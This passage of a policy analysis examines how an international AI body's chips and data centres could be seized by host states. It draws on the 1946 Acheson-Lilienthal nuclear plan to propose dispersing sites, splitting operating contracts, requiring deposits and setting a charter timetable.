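| State A's chips | Who controls the site | State A's own law | International law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In State A, given outright | State A | The government needs authority to take them, and may have to pay | A seizure breaches any immunity still in force, and the body can claim the chips or their value |
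| In State A, on loan | State A | The government owns them but may have to wait for the loan to end | State A can demand them when the loan ends, but officials need the body's consent to enter |
| In State B, given outright | State B | A seizure order has no force in State B | State A has no right to them |
| In State B, on loan | State B | The government owns them but cannot send officials to collect them | State A can demand them when the loan ends, and State B must let them leave if it has promised to |

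Owning the machines does not give State A's officials a right to enter the body's premises. If the body refused to open the data centre at the end of a loan, State A would be expected to use the agreed dispute procedure. The founders could avoid this standoff with a clause giving the body's advance consent for named technicians to collect listed equipment once the loan has ended.

State A's police cannot act in State B without State B's permission, but State A may have influence over the company that runs a data centre there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and Nie, 2025) reviews 775 data centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often the operator's nationality could expose them to a foreign government's authority. It concludes that the United States could use American operators to regulate chips already installed abroad, and that a country does not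 necessarily control a data centre built on its territory.

If a company from State A ran the data centre in State B, State A could order it to stop serving the body. State B might then order it to continue, and the company could not obey both governments. Neither order would change who owned the chips. The company might be able to cut the body off remotely, but removing the chips would still require someone in State B to let them leave the site.

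### Spreading the sites

Because legal remedies are slow and uncertain, the founders might try to make seizure less worthwhile. American officials considered the problem of seizure in 1946, when they proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan for the State Department. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants.

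The consultants did not expect guards to stop a country from seizing a plant on its own territory. Any UN force on the site, they wrote, "could be little more than a token". They wanted the charter itself to spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". If one nation seized the plants on its soil, the others would not be at a disadvantage because they would have similar plants on theirs.

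*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* adds that a seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and that the offender would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war. To preserve that delay, the authority would keep its stocks small and, where practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs. The United States presented a revised plan to the UN in June 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it and no such authority was created. The IAEA's later rule against concentrating large amounts of material in one country is a more modest version of the idea.

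In an AI body, the size of each host's share would matter a great deal. If nine founders each hosted a ninth of the computing power, a founder that seized its own sites would have about 11% of the total, and the others would have 89%. Under Forethought's published plan, the United States could seize half, which would give it as much as all the other founders combined, and it would also have its own companies' chips. Because the location of the computing power would favour the United States, the plan's kill switches and divided weights would have to work.

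Dispersal would also provide less delay than it did for nuclear plants. A seized data centre could start useful work within days if its staff cooperated and the model weights were stored there. The founders could lengthen the delay by keeping a complete, usable copy of the newest model at as few sites as possible, much as the consultants wanted to keep bomb-ready material scarce, but this would slow training. If companies from one country operated every site, that country might be able to interrupt all of them, so the founders would also need to divide the operating contracts among companies from different countries.

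They could also make a seizure more expensive. An AI charter could back a compensation duty like ESA's with a deposit. Each host would place money or securities in another member's country, roughly equal in value to the body's property on the host's territory. A tribunal could then pay the body from the deposit without the host's cooperation. For State A, the deposit would start at $5 billion and fall with the value of the chips, so the government would always stand to lose about as much abroad as it could seize at home. Legislatures that had just paid for the chips might be reluctant to set aside the same sum again.

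The risk of seizure would be highest in the early years, because the first sites would be wherever the founders already had chips, buildings and power. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that existing plants would stay in the United States during the transition, so the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down. The other founders of an AI body would see a similar advantage for the largest host as a reason to delay or to seek guarantees. They could ask for a timetable in the charter that lowered the largest host's share by fixed dates, and hold back some of their own contributions until the host met each target. The charter would have to include the timetable from the start, because the largest host could probably block a later amendment.
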